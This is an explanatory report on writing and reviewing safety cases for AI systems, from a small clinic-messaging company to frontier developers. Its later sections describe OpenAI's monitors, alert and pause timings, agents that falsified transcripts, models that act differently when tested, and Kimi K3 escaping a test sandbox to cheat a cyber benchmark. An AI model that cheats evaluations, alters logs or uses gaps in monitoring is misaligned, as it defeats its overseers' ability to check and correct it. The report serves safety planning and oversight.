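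Lack of skill would explain bad safety cases better than missing ones. Oskrochi and colleagues say that clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it self-led and online. They add that officers need the confidence to challenge senior managers during a purchase or software release. Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues in *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards* that officers have never had enough time, authority or protection for the role. Flashman thinks the standards are sound but that organisations have reduced them to paperwork for procurement.

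A small supplier's customers may never ask for its safety case. The supplier should send it to them anyway, and ask to see the customers' safety cases before switching the product on.

### A plan for the clinic company

Suppose that the two pilot clinics treat NHS patients in England. The company needs a small set of documents:

- a clinical risk management plan of two or three pages, with the severity and likelihood ratings and the names of the people responsible;
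- the hazard log;
- a case report of about ten pages, including the table of claims with their evidence, versions and expiry dates;
- a supplier file with the contract, the system card, the provider's notices and the list of unknowns;
- the test records, including failed runs;
- two pages of instructions for the clinics, listing every transferred control and explaining how to work without the assistant.

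Each clinic adds its own hazard log and case report. NHS England offers templates, and suppliers can prepare one for their customers. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for instance, leaves spaces for the healthcare organisation's name, requires approval by that organisation's safety officer, and includes a yearly review of the supplier's updates. A template saves writing time, but the clinic still has to work out what is different about its own staff and patients. Oskrochi and colleagues mention safety cases that organisations took from elsewhere and barely adapted.

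The founder decides whether to launch and is accountable for that decision. The lead engineer is responsible for the tests and technical measures. A nurse who works for the company one day a week serves as clinical safety officer, with a written right to stop a release and to contact the clinics directly. Without that right, the officer would depend entirely on the founder, who has the strongest motive to launch. An outside engineer with experience of health software looks for flaws in the safety case. At each clinic, the medical lead accepts the remaining risk and a clinical safety officer signs the clinic's safety case. The clinics could share an officer but would still need separate assessments.

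The effort figures in the next table are guesses for this invented company. A real company might need half as much time or three times as much.

| Step | Who leads | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle the operating context and whether the assistant is a medical device | Founder | 3 |
| 2. List and rate the hazards with staff from both clinics | Company's safety officer | 5 |
| 3. Collect the provider's documents and agree the contract | Founder | 4 |
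| 4. Build the limits on what the assistant can do, and have someone confirm them | Lead engineer | 7 |
| 5. Test the grave hazards | Lead engineer | 36 |
| 6. Write the case report and the clinics' instructions | Company's safety officer | 10 |
| 7. Answer the outside engineer's objections | Lead engineer | 5 |
| 8. Write the clinics' own safety cases | Clinics' safety officers | 12 for both |
| 9. Decide whether to start the pilot | Founder and medical leads | 3 |
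| **Total before the pilot** | | **85** |
| 10. Review every reply in the first three months | Outside clinicians | 80 |

The contract comes before the tests because testing a version that the provider is about to withdraw would be wasted work. The design limits also come before the tests because engineers don't need a large test for a hazard they have already removed.

Collecting 299 old emergency messages from several clinics and removing patients' names would take about a third of the 36 days of testing. Clinicians would need four days to judge the drafts, at five minutes per draft. A similar test for wrong medicines might take eight days, because the messages are easier to find. The remaining days would cover an outage drill, an attack by an outsider and a trial at both clinics with dangerous drafts hidden among ordinary ones.

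Writing the safety case is a small part of the work. Reviewing the pilot takes the longest, because 6,000 replies at five minutes each take 500 hours. If the assistant saves clinicians one minute per message, it will save only 100 hours during the pilot. The clinics should know before they agree that the pilot will take more staff time than it saves. The company may well have to pay for the reviewers.

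At £500 a day, the plan would cost about £42,500 before the pilot and £82,500 by the end of its first three months. Income from two clinics would never cover that, so a company that expects only two customers should probably build something simpler. With more customers, the company can reuse most of the work. A third clinic with similar patients might need only nine more days of work before it starts, six for its own safety case and three for a trial with its staff.

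### When to narrow the product or not launch

If the company cannot get enough evidence about a grave hazard, it should narrow the product. Suppose no other clinic will share its old emergency messages, and the two pilot clinics receive so few that the company would need years to support its claim about missed emergencies. It could replace the free-text box with a menu of administrative requests, such as changing an appointment or asking whether a prescription is ready. Patients could not describe symptoms to the assistant, and it would not give advice about doses. The company would still have to show that patients with symptoms can easily find how to reach a clinician, and that nobody receives another patient's information. Both are much easier to test than the original claim.

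The company should not launch the assistant at a clinic that cannot carry out the controls transferred to it, has no safety case of its own, or has too few staff to answer messages when the assistant is off. The other clinic can go ahead.

It should not launch anywhere if:

- a grave hazard still depends on the provider's assurances alone;
- the provider can change the model without notice, and the company has no reliable way to notice and switch to a fallback;
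- no qualified safety officer has the time to review the case and the power to stop the release;
- an outside reviewer has found a serious flaw that the company has not answered.

Waiting could also do harm, because about 2 in 1,000 messages already go dangerously wrong at these clinics without the assistant, and a good assistant might prevent some of those failures. But until the company has tested it, nobody knows whether it would prevent more failures than it causes. The menu version would let the company help the clinics with routine requests while it collects the emergency messages it needs for the full product.

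## Developers that train their own models with a small safety team

Unlike the clinic company, which had only its provider's account of how its model was developed, a developer that trains its own model has full access to it, but may have few specialists to test it. Anyone who tests whether a model could help with a biological weapon has to know which laboratory steps beginners get wrong. Tests of a model's hacking ability need people who can break into computer systems. Tests for loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's attempts to direct it or shut it down, need researchers who can recognise deception in long transcripts.

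A hypothetical developer with 80 employees trains a general-purpose model that is especially good at software engineering. Five of the employees work on safety: a lead, two test engineers, a security engineer and an analyst who maintains the safety case. None is a biologist. The model is behind the frontier, and the founders want to publish its parameters. The team needs a full safety case unless it can show that the model could not contribute to a disaster, so it should first measure how far the model is behind the frontier.

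### What smaller developers promise to test

Four of the policies in METR's comparison come from developers outside the leading laboratories. Magic is a start-up that builds coding models, and Cohere sells models to businesses. NAVER, from South Korea, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, are large technology companies that also train models. The table's entries for Magic, G42 and Cohere come from METR's comparison. The entries for NAVER come from its first framework (NAVER, 2024) and the successor, *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (NAVER, 2026).

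| Framework | Dangers covered | What it promises to test, and when | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | Cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, biological weapons | Full tests for dangerous capabilities once a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark | Halt development if the tests are not ready; delay or pause it if a model crosses a "red line" |
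| G42 | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Benchmarks at the outset, then in-depth tests if these cannot rule out the capability | Restrict release or pause development if the required protections are out of reach |
| NAVER, 2024 | Loss of control, misuse | Loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold | Withhold the system until safeguards work |
| NAVER, 2026 | Physical harm, economic harm, unjust discrimination | Impact assessment before launch for high-impact services in high-risk fields, then continued evaluation | Safety measures suited to the service |
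| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | METR lists no schedule | METR lists no conditions for halting |

Magic's rule suits a small team because one engineer can run a coding benchmark and compare the score with the limit. It postpones the expensive tests until the model is capable enough to warrant them. But the 50% limit is now low. According to METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% in 2024, so a competitive coding model trained today would almost certainly exceed the limit. The rule could also miss a model that is poor at coding but good at biology.

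G42 saves work by relying on outside evaluations of other models. If its model scores below one that evaluators have found to be "definitively below" a danger threshold, G42 presumes that its model is below the threshold too. This presumption is only as reliable as the outside evaluation. The method also becomes less useful for assessing hacking ability as more leading models cross the threshold, because a developer then has to compare its model with older and weaker ones.

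NAVER's quarterly check for loss of control does not appear in its 2026 framework, which concentrates on services. NAVER made this change because the same model can pose different risks in different services, and one service may now combine several models. That is a good reason to add reviews of services, but a review of a shopping assistant will not show whether the underlying model could help with a weapon. NAVER has meanwhile strengthened its organisation by setting up an AI Safety Center in March 2026, and a board committee makes the final decisions.

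Cohere's list covers harms that its business customers could plausibly face. However, METR finds no capability thresholds in the policy, so the policy doesn't define when Cohere should start considering larger harms.

### Starting with cheap tests

METR's pre-frontier framework is a template for developers in this position. Under the framework, a model is treated as posing no catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions: it scores below set thresholds on general benchmarks, it scores well below experts and leading models on benchmarks for dangerous skills, and nobody has specially trained it on chemical or biological data. If it fails any condition, the developer must test it thoroughly. The third condition covers specially trained models, which Magic's rule can miss.

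METR leaves the limits blank and gives reference scores from 2024, so a developer needs newer scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published scores for several models on Cybench, the set of hacking problems. GPT-5 solved 73.5%, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 49.5% and the first version of DeepSeek R1 16.7%.

The invented developer can't directly compare its own score with these, because scores depend on the tools and the number of attempts a model gets. It can check its test set-up by downloading gpt-oss and running it there. If gpt-oss solves only 30% of the tasks, the team is probably failing to bring out what models can do, and its own model's score is probably too low as well.

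METR's template also asks developers to include a forecast in a "pre-scaleup safety case", which a third party must approve before training continues. Suppose the model solved 6%, 10% and 14% of the problems after successive doublings of training compute, and the team's limit is 25%. If the trend continues, two more doublings would bring the score to 22%. A three-point margin is too small to justify two doublings, so the team should plan for one and then measure again.

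### The EU's route for similar models

The EU Code of Practice has a formal procedure for comparing a new model with an accepted one. It is for signatories whose models exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but smaller developers can use the conditions as a checklist. According to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the accepted model, or "safe reference model", must meet three conditions:

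- It was on the market before the Code's safety chapter appeared, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer can see enough of how it works. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For anyone else's, it assumes it only if the developer has everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters.
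- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on quick benchmarks of general capability and of the dangerous capability. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
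- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and nothing else the developer knows of, suggests a material increase in risk.

The developer applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model could meet them for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. The developer also adds a safety margin for what it does not know.

If the model qualifies for a risk, the developer can skip independent outside evaluation of that risk before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update its Model Report every six months, but it still has to write the first report and justify the comparison in it. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a developer that trains three sizes of a model together. The developer can assess the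 largest thoroughly and do much less for the smaller two if they have similar protections.

The visibility condition rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model, so G42's presumption would often fail the Code's test even if the benchmark scores were right.

Comparing each new model only with the last accepted one can miss a large increase that builds up in small steps. Suppose a developer uses a test of 40 problems, and its accepted model solves 30% of them. If the results are independent, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so the developer could easily mistake a true rise of 4 points for noise. After eight releases that each add 4 points, the model would solve 62% of the problems, and the developer might not have noticed a rise at any single release.

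It is unclear whether the Code permits such a chain. A later reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process", and the conditions do not specify whether a model that skipped the outside evaluation meets this requirement. If it does, each model can serve as the reference model for the next. But when a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and with a chain it might have to do this for several models at once.

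A small team can avoid the problem by comparing every new model with the same fully assessed model, using a larger test, and setting a limit on the total increase in score. For example, the team would do a new full assessment once a model scored 5 points above the fully assessed one, even if it scored only slightly higher than the previous model.

### What an open-weight case has to cover

Releasing a model's weights openly is the hardest decision for such a team, because afterwards the developer can't recall the model, monitor its use or keep people from changing it. A safety case for the release therefore can't rely on account bans or filters on the developer's servers.

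The main claim therefore has to cover the versions other people could make, which requires an assumption about how much they would spend. For hacking, the invented developer might claim:

> Nobody who spends up to £50,000 on further training and tools can make this model better at attacking computer systems than they could make the best open-weight model already available for the same money.

To test this, the team spends the money itself. It removes its model's refusals, trains the model on published examples of attacks, gives it hacking tools, and does the same to the rival model. It should also record the results after spending £5,000 and £15,000. If its own model's results get closer to the rival's as spending rises, an attacker with more money might push them past the rival's, so the claim needs a wider margin.

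The safety case for an open-weight model also has to remain valid for years, since people may use the parameters with tools that do not exist yet. The developer cannot respond to a new technique by restricting access, as it could with a hosted model, so the case needs a large enough safety margin to hold as techniques improve.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Some developers try to make open release safer by leaving dangerous material out of training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer Moonshot AI did this in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks so that its open-weight model would not extend what freely available models can do. It then measured the effect with its own test of how well the model could exploit real software flaws.

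| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Comparing the two versions of K3.1 Pro gives good evidence that removing the material weakened the skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that such an account is unusual in a model launch. The removal had only a modest effect, reducing the gain over K3 by 9.5 points, or about a sixth of the 57.2 points the score would otherwise have risen. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

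The figures cannot support an inability argument. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed quotes their finding that K3 could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when given direction and initial network access. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that K3's safeguards did not block such work. K3 scored 33.3%, so a score of 81% is not evidence that a model is unable to carry out these attacks.

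The figures also do not cover modified versions. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. Further training of the same base therefore raised the score by nearly 48 points, even without the hacking material. Few attackers could afford that much training, but recovering the last 9.5 points might be far cheaper. Training the released model on the removed material until it gets back to 90.5% would show how much that costs. The jump also shows that forecasts based only on the first stage of training can miss large gains.

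The evidence better supports a narrow comparative claim that, on this test, K3.1 Pro is no better at hacking than an open DeepSeek model. This comparison helps the safety case only if the DeepSeek model was itself safe enough to release. Otherwise each developer can justify its model by pointing to the one released before it, and small increases in risk add up across the industry, as they can within one company.

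Moonshot released both models in stages. It offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised to release the parameters by 4 November. For K3, the planned gap between the hosted release and the open release was 11 days. Both gaps are short, since the Code describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations and a team also needs time to act on the results.

### A plan for five people

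The hypothetical team can run some tests itself, buy others, borrow reference models and documents, and share work with another small developer. The effort figures are guesses and cover one major release.

| Task | How | Own days | Outside days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quick benchmarks at every doubling of training compute and after each later stage | Run | 25 | 0 |
| 2. The same benchmarks on a reference model | Borrow an open-weight model | 15 | 0 |
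| 3. Further training that imitates attackers | Run | 40 | 0 |
| 4. Hacking tests | Run, with hired experts | 20 | 30 |
| 5. Biology tests | Buy | 10 | 40 |
| 6. Loss-of-control tests | Share, and buy a review | 20 | 15 |
| 7. The safety case and an outside attack on it | Borrow a template, write the case, buy the attack | 35 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **165** | **95** |

Two major releases a year would take 330 of the team's roughly 1,100 working days, which leaves time for smaller updates, monitoring and incidents. At £1,000 a day, the outside specialists would cost £95,000 per release. If the model is still far below an accepted reference model on every dangerous skill after task 3, the team can shorten tasks 4 to 6.

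For task 4, the security engineer has to isolate the test machines. Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online. In *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, Paganini relays advice to deny all network access by default instead of blocking a list of forbidden sites, and to check the commands and network traffic as well as the score.

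For task 6, two small developers could use the same tests and read each other's transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. Each would get a reader with no stake in the result. This would help less with biology if neither team has a biologist.

For task 7, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is free to copy and covers the main duties under the EU Code and California's law. It also suggests running quick tests when compute doubles. METR warns that the document does not reduce risks to acceptable levels, so the team should borrow its structure and write its own argument.

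The team should ask a government institute or another outside evaluator for help if:

- a quick test brings the model within the safety margin of a limit;
- nobody on the team has worked for several years in the field that a test covers;
- the test needs secret information, as some weapons tests do, in which case only a government institute may be able to run it;
- the developer wants to publish parameters that would set a new record among open models for a dangerous skill.

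The developer should ask an institute for an evaluation months before the planned release, since the institute may decline or be busy, and have a commercial evaluator in reserve. Small companies that have signed the EU Code can also ask the AI Office for support. If a signatory searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, the Code lets it go ahead without one, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty. It could do this by admitting fewer users to a hosted model, but it should delay the release of an open-weight model.

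Hosted release is the only defensible choice when the safety argument depends on filters, identity checks or monitoring, when an affordable modification takes the model over a limit, or when an important test is unfinished. Five people cannot watch a service day and night, so the software should suspend suspicious accounts automatically, and staff can decide in the morning whether to restore them. The developer can begin with a few customers it knows and add more as evidence accumulates. If even a small hosted release needs protections that the team cannot maintain, the developer should not release the model.

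Suppose the engineering model stays well below the reference model at hacking, even after £50,000 of further training, but the biologists the developer wants to hire are not available until March. Until then, the developer can host the model on its own servers for known engineering firms and block questions about dangerous biology. The firms will have to wait to run the model on their own computers, so that the developer can still switch it off if the biologists find a problem.

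## How the largest developers prepare, challenge and approve their cases

Unlike the five-person team, which has to hire most of its critics, the largest developers have enough staff for one group to write a safety case, another to challenge it and a third to decide whether to approve it. OpenAI published guidelines for dividing the work this way in September 2026. But all of these people work for the company that wants to build the model, so the value of the process depends largely on whether the critics and decision-makers can stop the company from building it.

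### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's guidelines, dated 28 September, apply before and during frontier reinforcement learning runs. A developer therefore has to argue that it can train the model safely before it knows much about what the finished model will do. OpenAI calls the guidelines initial and says it is working on a framework to codify them.

卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, that each case should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and software check the training data and the graders that score the model's answers. AI agents look for training tasks that a model could win by cheating, and repair them. The developer also tracks whether the model notices that it is being tested and behaves differently.

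Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. The developer secures both the isolated environment in which the model runs and the research computers underneath it, and keeps a red team attacking them. It stores records of the agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, which matters because agents falsified parts of some transcripts in July. The monitoring system has to catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically.

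The developer should also be able to trace everything it did with a model that turns out to be misaligned, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. For example, it may have used the model to write training data for a second model or to grade that model's answers. The second model's safety case would then depend partly on the first model's honesty, and the developer might have to repeat some of the training.

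Once the training team has written its case, someone else writes a *dissent report*. The dissenter looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the overall risk, and the training team has to reply. Without the independent risk assessment, the team could answer each small objection separately while their combined risk was still too high.

The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. OpenAI's earlier process gave its safety advisers no veto. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decisions.

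Separate vetoes catch more bad cases than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a case. At least one will spot it 87.5% of the time, but two or more will do so only 50% of the time. Vetoes also stop more good cases. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound case in ten, about 27% of sound cases will be vetoed, whereas about 3% would be rejected by a majority. Vetoes are the better choice if a wrongly stopped run can resume a week later but a wrongly started one could do lasting harm.

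It is optimistic to assume that the reviewers' judgments are independent, because three people who read the same document will tend to miss the same flaw. The dissent report helps by giving them a second account of the risk. A veto also offers little protection if using it damages the reviewer's career or if the chief executive can quietly overrule it.

OpenAI wants the leaders responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Reviews that simply penalise incidents would give leaders a reason not to look for them. The company would do better to reward leaders for finding problems early, even when that delays the model.

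Auditors should have enough access to check that the safety case is valid, and internal oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to read it. The developer also needs a plan for pausing every affected run as soon as it discovers something that may invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. Under the guidelines, the team pauses before it knows whether the flaw is serious. Proving that could take weeks, and a team in the middle of an expensive run will be tempted to continue in the meantime.

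After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments that change or repeat parts of the training to find out why the model misbehaved. Staff receive regular updates and can ask to see the original transcripts. The developer tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

### What OpenAI has done so far

Some of these practices are older than the guidelines. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. In August 2026, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as its model Sol. For Astra, it extended the rule to all use with tools.

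The new system first uses simple detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions, the events leading up to them and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

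The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as producing the model output it monitors. Its share of the company's total computing is lower, because the total includes other work, such as updating the model's parameters. If monitored output took up half of the total, monitoring would take up about a tenth. OpenAI says the computing needed for monitoring varies greatly between types of work. It also says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays", but gives no figure.

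In November, OpenAI introduced a system for stopping models quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails.

Stopping a model, which takes 35 seconds, was probably never the slowest step. The August targets allow half an hour for the alert and another half-hour for people to judge it, so a serious problem could continue for almost an hour after the system flagged it. A safety case would have to show that nothing irreversible can happen in that time, or that something faster blocks the worst actions. OpenAI has added such a block for at least one event. It trains models in environments without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according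 to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

There is less public evidence about the arguments and the reviews. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, including a system card, an update on how OpenAI detects misalignment and the announcement of Control Room. None of the titles announces a completed safety case, a dissent report or the promised framework. OpenAI may have written all three and kept them private, but outsiders cannot tell whether a dissenter found anything serious or whether a reviewer has ever used the veto.

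Outside auditors have made some progress on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. By 19 November, *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was referring to the company's "new somewhat embedded evaluators". How much these evaluators can see matters more than whether they work inside the company, because even an embedded auditor cannot verify a claim about monitoring without the logs of missed and ignored alerts.

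### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic publishes *risk reports*, which estimate how large the risk is and can in principle reach any conclusion. A safety case, by contrast, starts from the claim that a system is safe enough and argues for it. In practice the two overlap heavily, because a company that intends to keep training and selling its models needs the estimated risk to be small enough.

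In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models, along with a review by METR, an independent evaluator. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but disputed some of the reasoning. Publishing that disagreement helps readers find the report's weak points more than an endorsement alone would, because it shows which parts of the argument two informed groups see differently.

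According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 concludes that the company need not pause work on its most capable models if it follows the safeguards in the report. OpenAI slowed down the same month. The two companies had different models, safeguards and recent incidents, so their decisions do not show that one was more careful than the other. Because Anthropic's conclusion depends on following the safeguards, a reader needs evidence that staff follow them every day as well as evidence that they would work. The conclusion also has to remain justified when new information appears, such as the incident disclosures that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating.

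Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its commitments. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm. When the company updated the framework in September 2025, it said it reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of these levels. It also extended the practice to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This closes an important gap, because a company can use a model to write most of its code for months before any customer has access to the model.

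One round of outside review of its case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro took about four person-months, even though the case covers only one hazard and one model. At £1,000 a day, the rate the five-person developer would pay its specialists, the review would cost roughly £80,000. That is a lot for a small company but very little for a frontier laboratory, which can easily spend more on computing in a day. Cost therefore doesn't justify a large developer leaving its most important cases unreviewed, though qualified reviewers may be hard to find.

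Readers of a 186-page report on many risks can easily miss a premise on which several conclusions depend. They can examine every premise in a detailed case on one risk, but it doesn't cover the others. A large developer could avoid both problems by publishing a short overview, with a separate case, reviewer and list of open objections for each serious hazard.

Developers still have no common format for safety cases. The Frontier Model Forum reports only that "some developers" and outside researchers have begun to explore documents inspired by safety cases, and ways to turn tests of safeguards into estimates of residual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that new safety practices at frontier developers often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. A regulator who compared these companies' documents today would have trouble telling whether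 the differences reflect risk or only presentation.

### Why a safety case needs an opponent

People who write a safety case usually know what conclusion they are expected to reach, so they look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. They can do this without being dishonest. An engineer who has worked on a system for two years has good reasons to believe in it and, when tired, can easily assume that an unexplained result is a fault in the test.

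The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently written the case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork.

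The aircraft had an official independent adviser, QinetiQ, but the Review found that it had not properly checked the work. An independent reviewer can therefore fail in the same way as the people who wrote the case if nobody expects the reviewer to find anything. This is a reason to ask for a dissent report instead of a second signature. A reviewer can sign a case after a quick look, but has to find objections to write three pages against it.

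The Haddon-Cave Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. It recommended keeping safety cases, but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand.

Tight schedules make the bias worse. Greenblatt argues in a 2025 essay on high-assurance safety cases that AI companies are unlikely to produce them if very powerful AI arrives soon. A company that has run out of time can delay the model, admit that it is going ahead without a good argument, or lower its standard for a good argument. Lowering the standard is the easiest option, and the people writing the case may do it without noticing.

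A favourable safety case is stronger evidence when an opponent has looked for fatal flaws and found none. Suppose a company's staff would produce a favourable case for 98 out of 100 safe systems and 90 out of 100 unsafe ones. A favourable case then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by only about 8%, since 0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92. Now suppose an opponent finds a fatal flaw in 60% of the unsafe systems and mistakenly reports one in 10% of the safe ones. If the opponent finds nothing, the odds fall by more than half, since 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44. These numbers are invented, but in general even a long safety case is very weak evidence if the company would have written it whether or not the system was safe.

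Defenders of safety cases reply that structure limits the bias. In a numbered argument, the author has to state the step from "the tests went well" to "the system is safe", and a critic can then ask for the evidence behind it. Britain's AI Security Institute takes roughly this view. It wrote that it meant its 2024 sketches to map uncertainties and open problems, and that nobody should expect high confidence from them.

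The reply is partly right. A claim with an empty evidence column is hard to overlook, and anyone who read the Nimrod's hazard log could see which hazards were still open. But someone has to read the log and be willing to act on it, and structure does not help with hazards that nobody listed. The Institute itself is unsure how much structure is appropriate, and expects the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. Structure makes the opponent's work quicker, which is a good reason to have both a structured case and an opponent.

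Employees who argue against a safety case from inside the company also need protection. In October 2026, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, including a former co-lead of its safety cases programme, wrote to its oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni maintain that they had acted within the company's norms, and say they worry that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. The letter gives one side of a dispute, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the dismissals were fair, but its request for clear rules makes sense either way. People assigned to write a dissent report should know beforehand which documents they may read, whom they may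 consult and that nobody will punish them for a harsh conclusion.

### What a small organisation can copy

Most of these practices depend more on people and habits than on computing, so a small organisation can adopt cheaper versions of them. The costs below are guesses for a company of about ten people.

| Practice | Cheap version | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent report | Two small companies exchange safety cases, and each writes two pages against the other's | Two days per company |
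| Separate vetoes | The safety officer and someone at the customer must both agree to a release | An hour or two per release |
| Automatic pause | If nobody acknowledges a serious alert within 30 minutes, the software switches to its fallback | Two days of programming |
| Records nobody can alter | The logs go each night to storage from which staff cannot delete anything | Half a day, plus a small monthly fee |
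| Plan for pausing | One page on who switches off what, with a drill each year | One day |
| Access for auditors | A customer's reviewer can see all test results, including failed runs | Half a day |

The dissent report is the best place to start, because it can show that the others are looking at the wrong thing. It does not need to be long. Here is one that an engineer from another company might write about the clinic assistant:

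> The case's claim is that the assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies. Patients wrote all 299 test messages themselves, but the receptionists tell me about one message in ten comes from a relative. If the assistant missed 20% of the emergencies in those messages, it would miss at least 2% overall. I think there is a one in three chance that the claim is false. I would lower that to one in ten if the assistant handled 59 relatives' emergency messages without missing any.

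The report names a claim, explains how it could be false, gives an estimate and states what would change the writer's mind. The company does not have to agree with the estimate. It could collect the 59 messages or, until it has them, have the software withhold drafts when the sender is not the patient. If it does neither, it should write down why, so that the clinics can read its answer alongside the objection.

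Somebody the founder does not employ should hold at least one veto. In a company of ten, a safety officer who blocks a release might put a colleague's salary at risk, and everyone will know who did it. A clinic's medical lead can more easily say no. The clinics already have a veto in effect, since they can refuse to switch on a new version, but they can use it well only if they receive the dissent report before the release.

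An automatic pause needs an acceptable fallback while the system is off. The clinics can manage without drafts for a night, but an assistant that controlled a ventilator could not simply stop.

Small companies should leave some practices to the AI laboratories. For example, a company that rents a model cannot use detectors that inspect the model's internal activity.

### Whether safety cases can approve unsafe work

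All of this assumes that a good safety case is possible. Westover argued in November 2026 that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that safety cases may therefore legitimise unsafe work.

The first part of the argument is strong, because developers cannot make an inability argument for such a model, and the alternatives rest on guesses about attackers or on unfinished research. OpenAI concedes much of this by calling full safety cases an aspiration. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert opinions, reports that some cases for catastrophic risks may be possible but that comprehensive ones are unlikely for at least four years. The experts saw the largest gaps in basic science, technical safety and agreement on method.

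The second part also requires that developers write safety cases anyway and that decision-makers accept them. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A company might require a safety case for every frontier run. The training team cannot write a compelling one, so it writes the best it can. The reviewers know that nobody could have done better, and they approve it because it seems unfair to reject good work for failing an impossible standard. The board then hears that the run has an approved safety case, and the record no longer mentions the doubts everyone had at the start.

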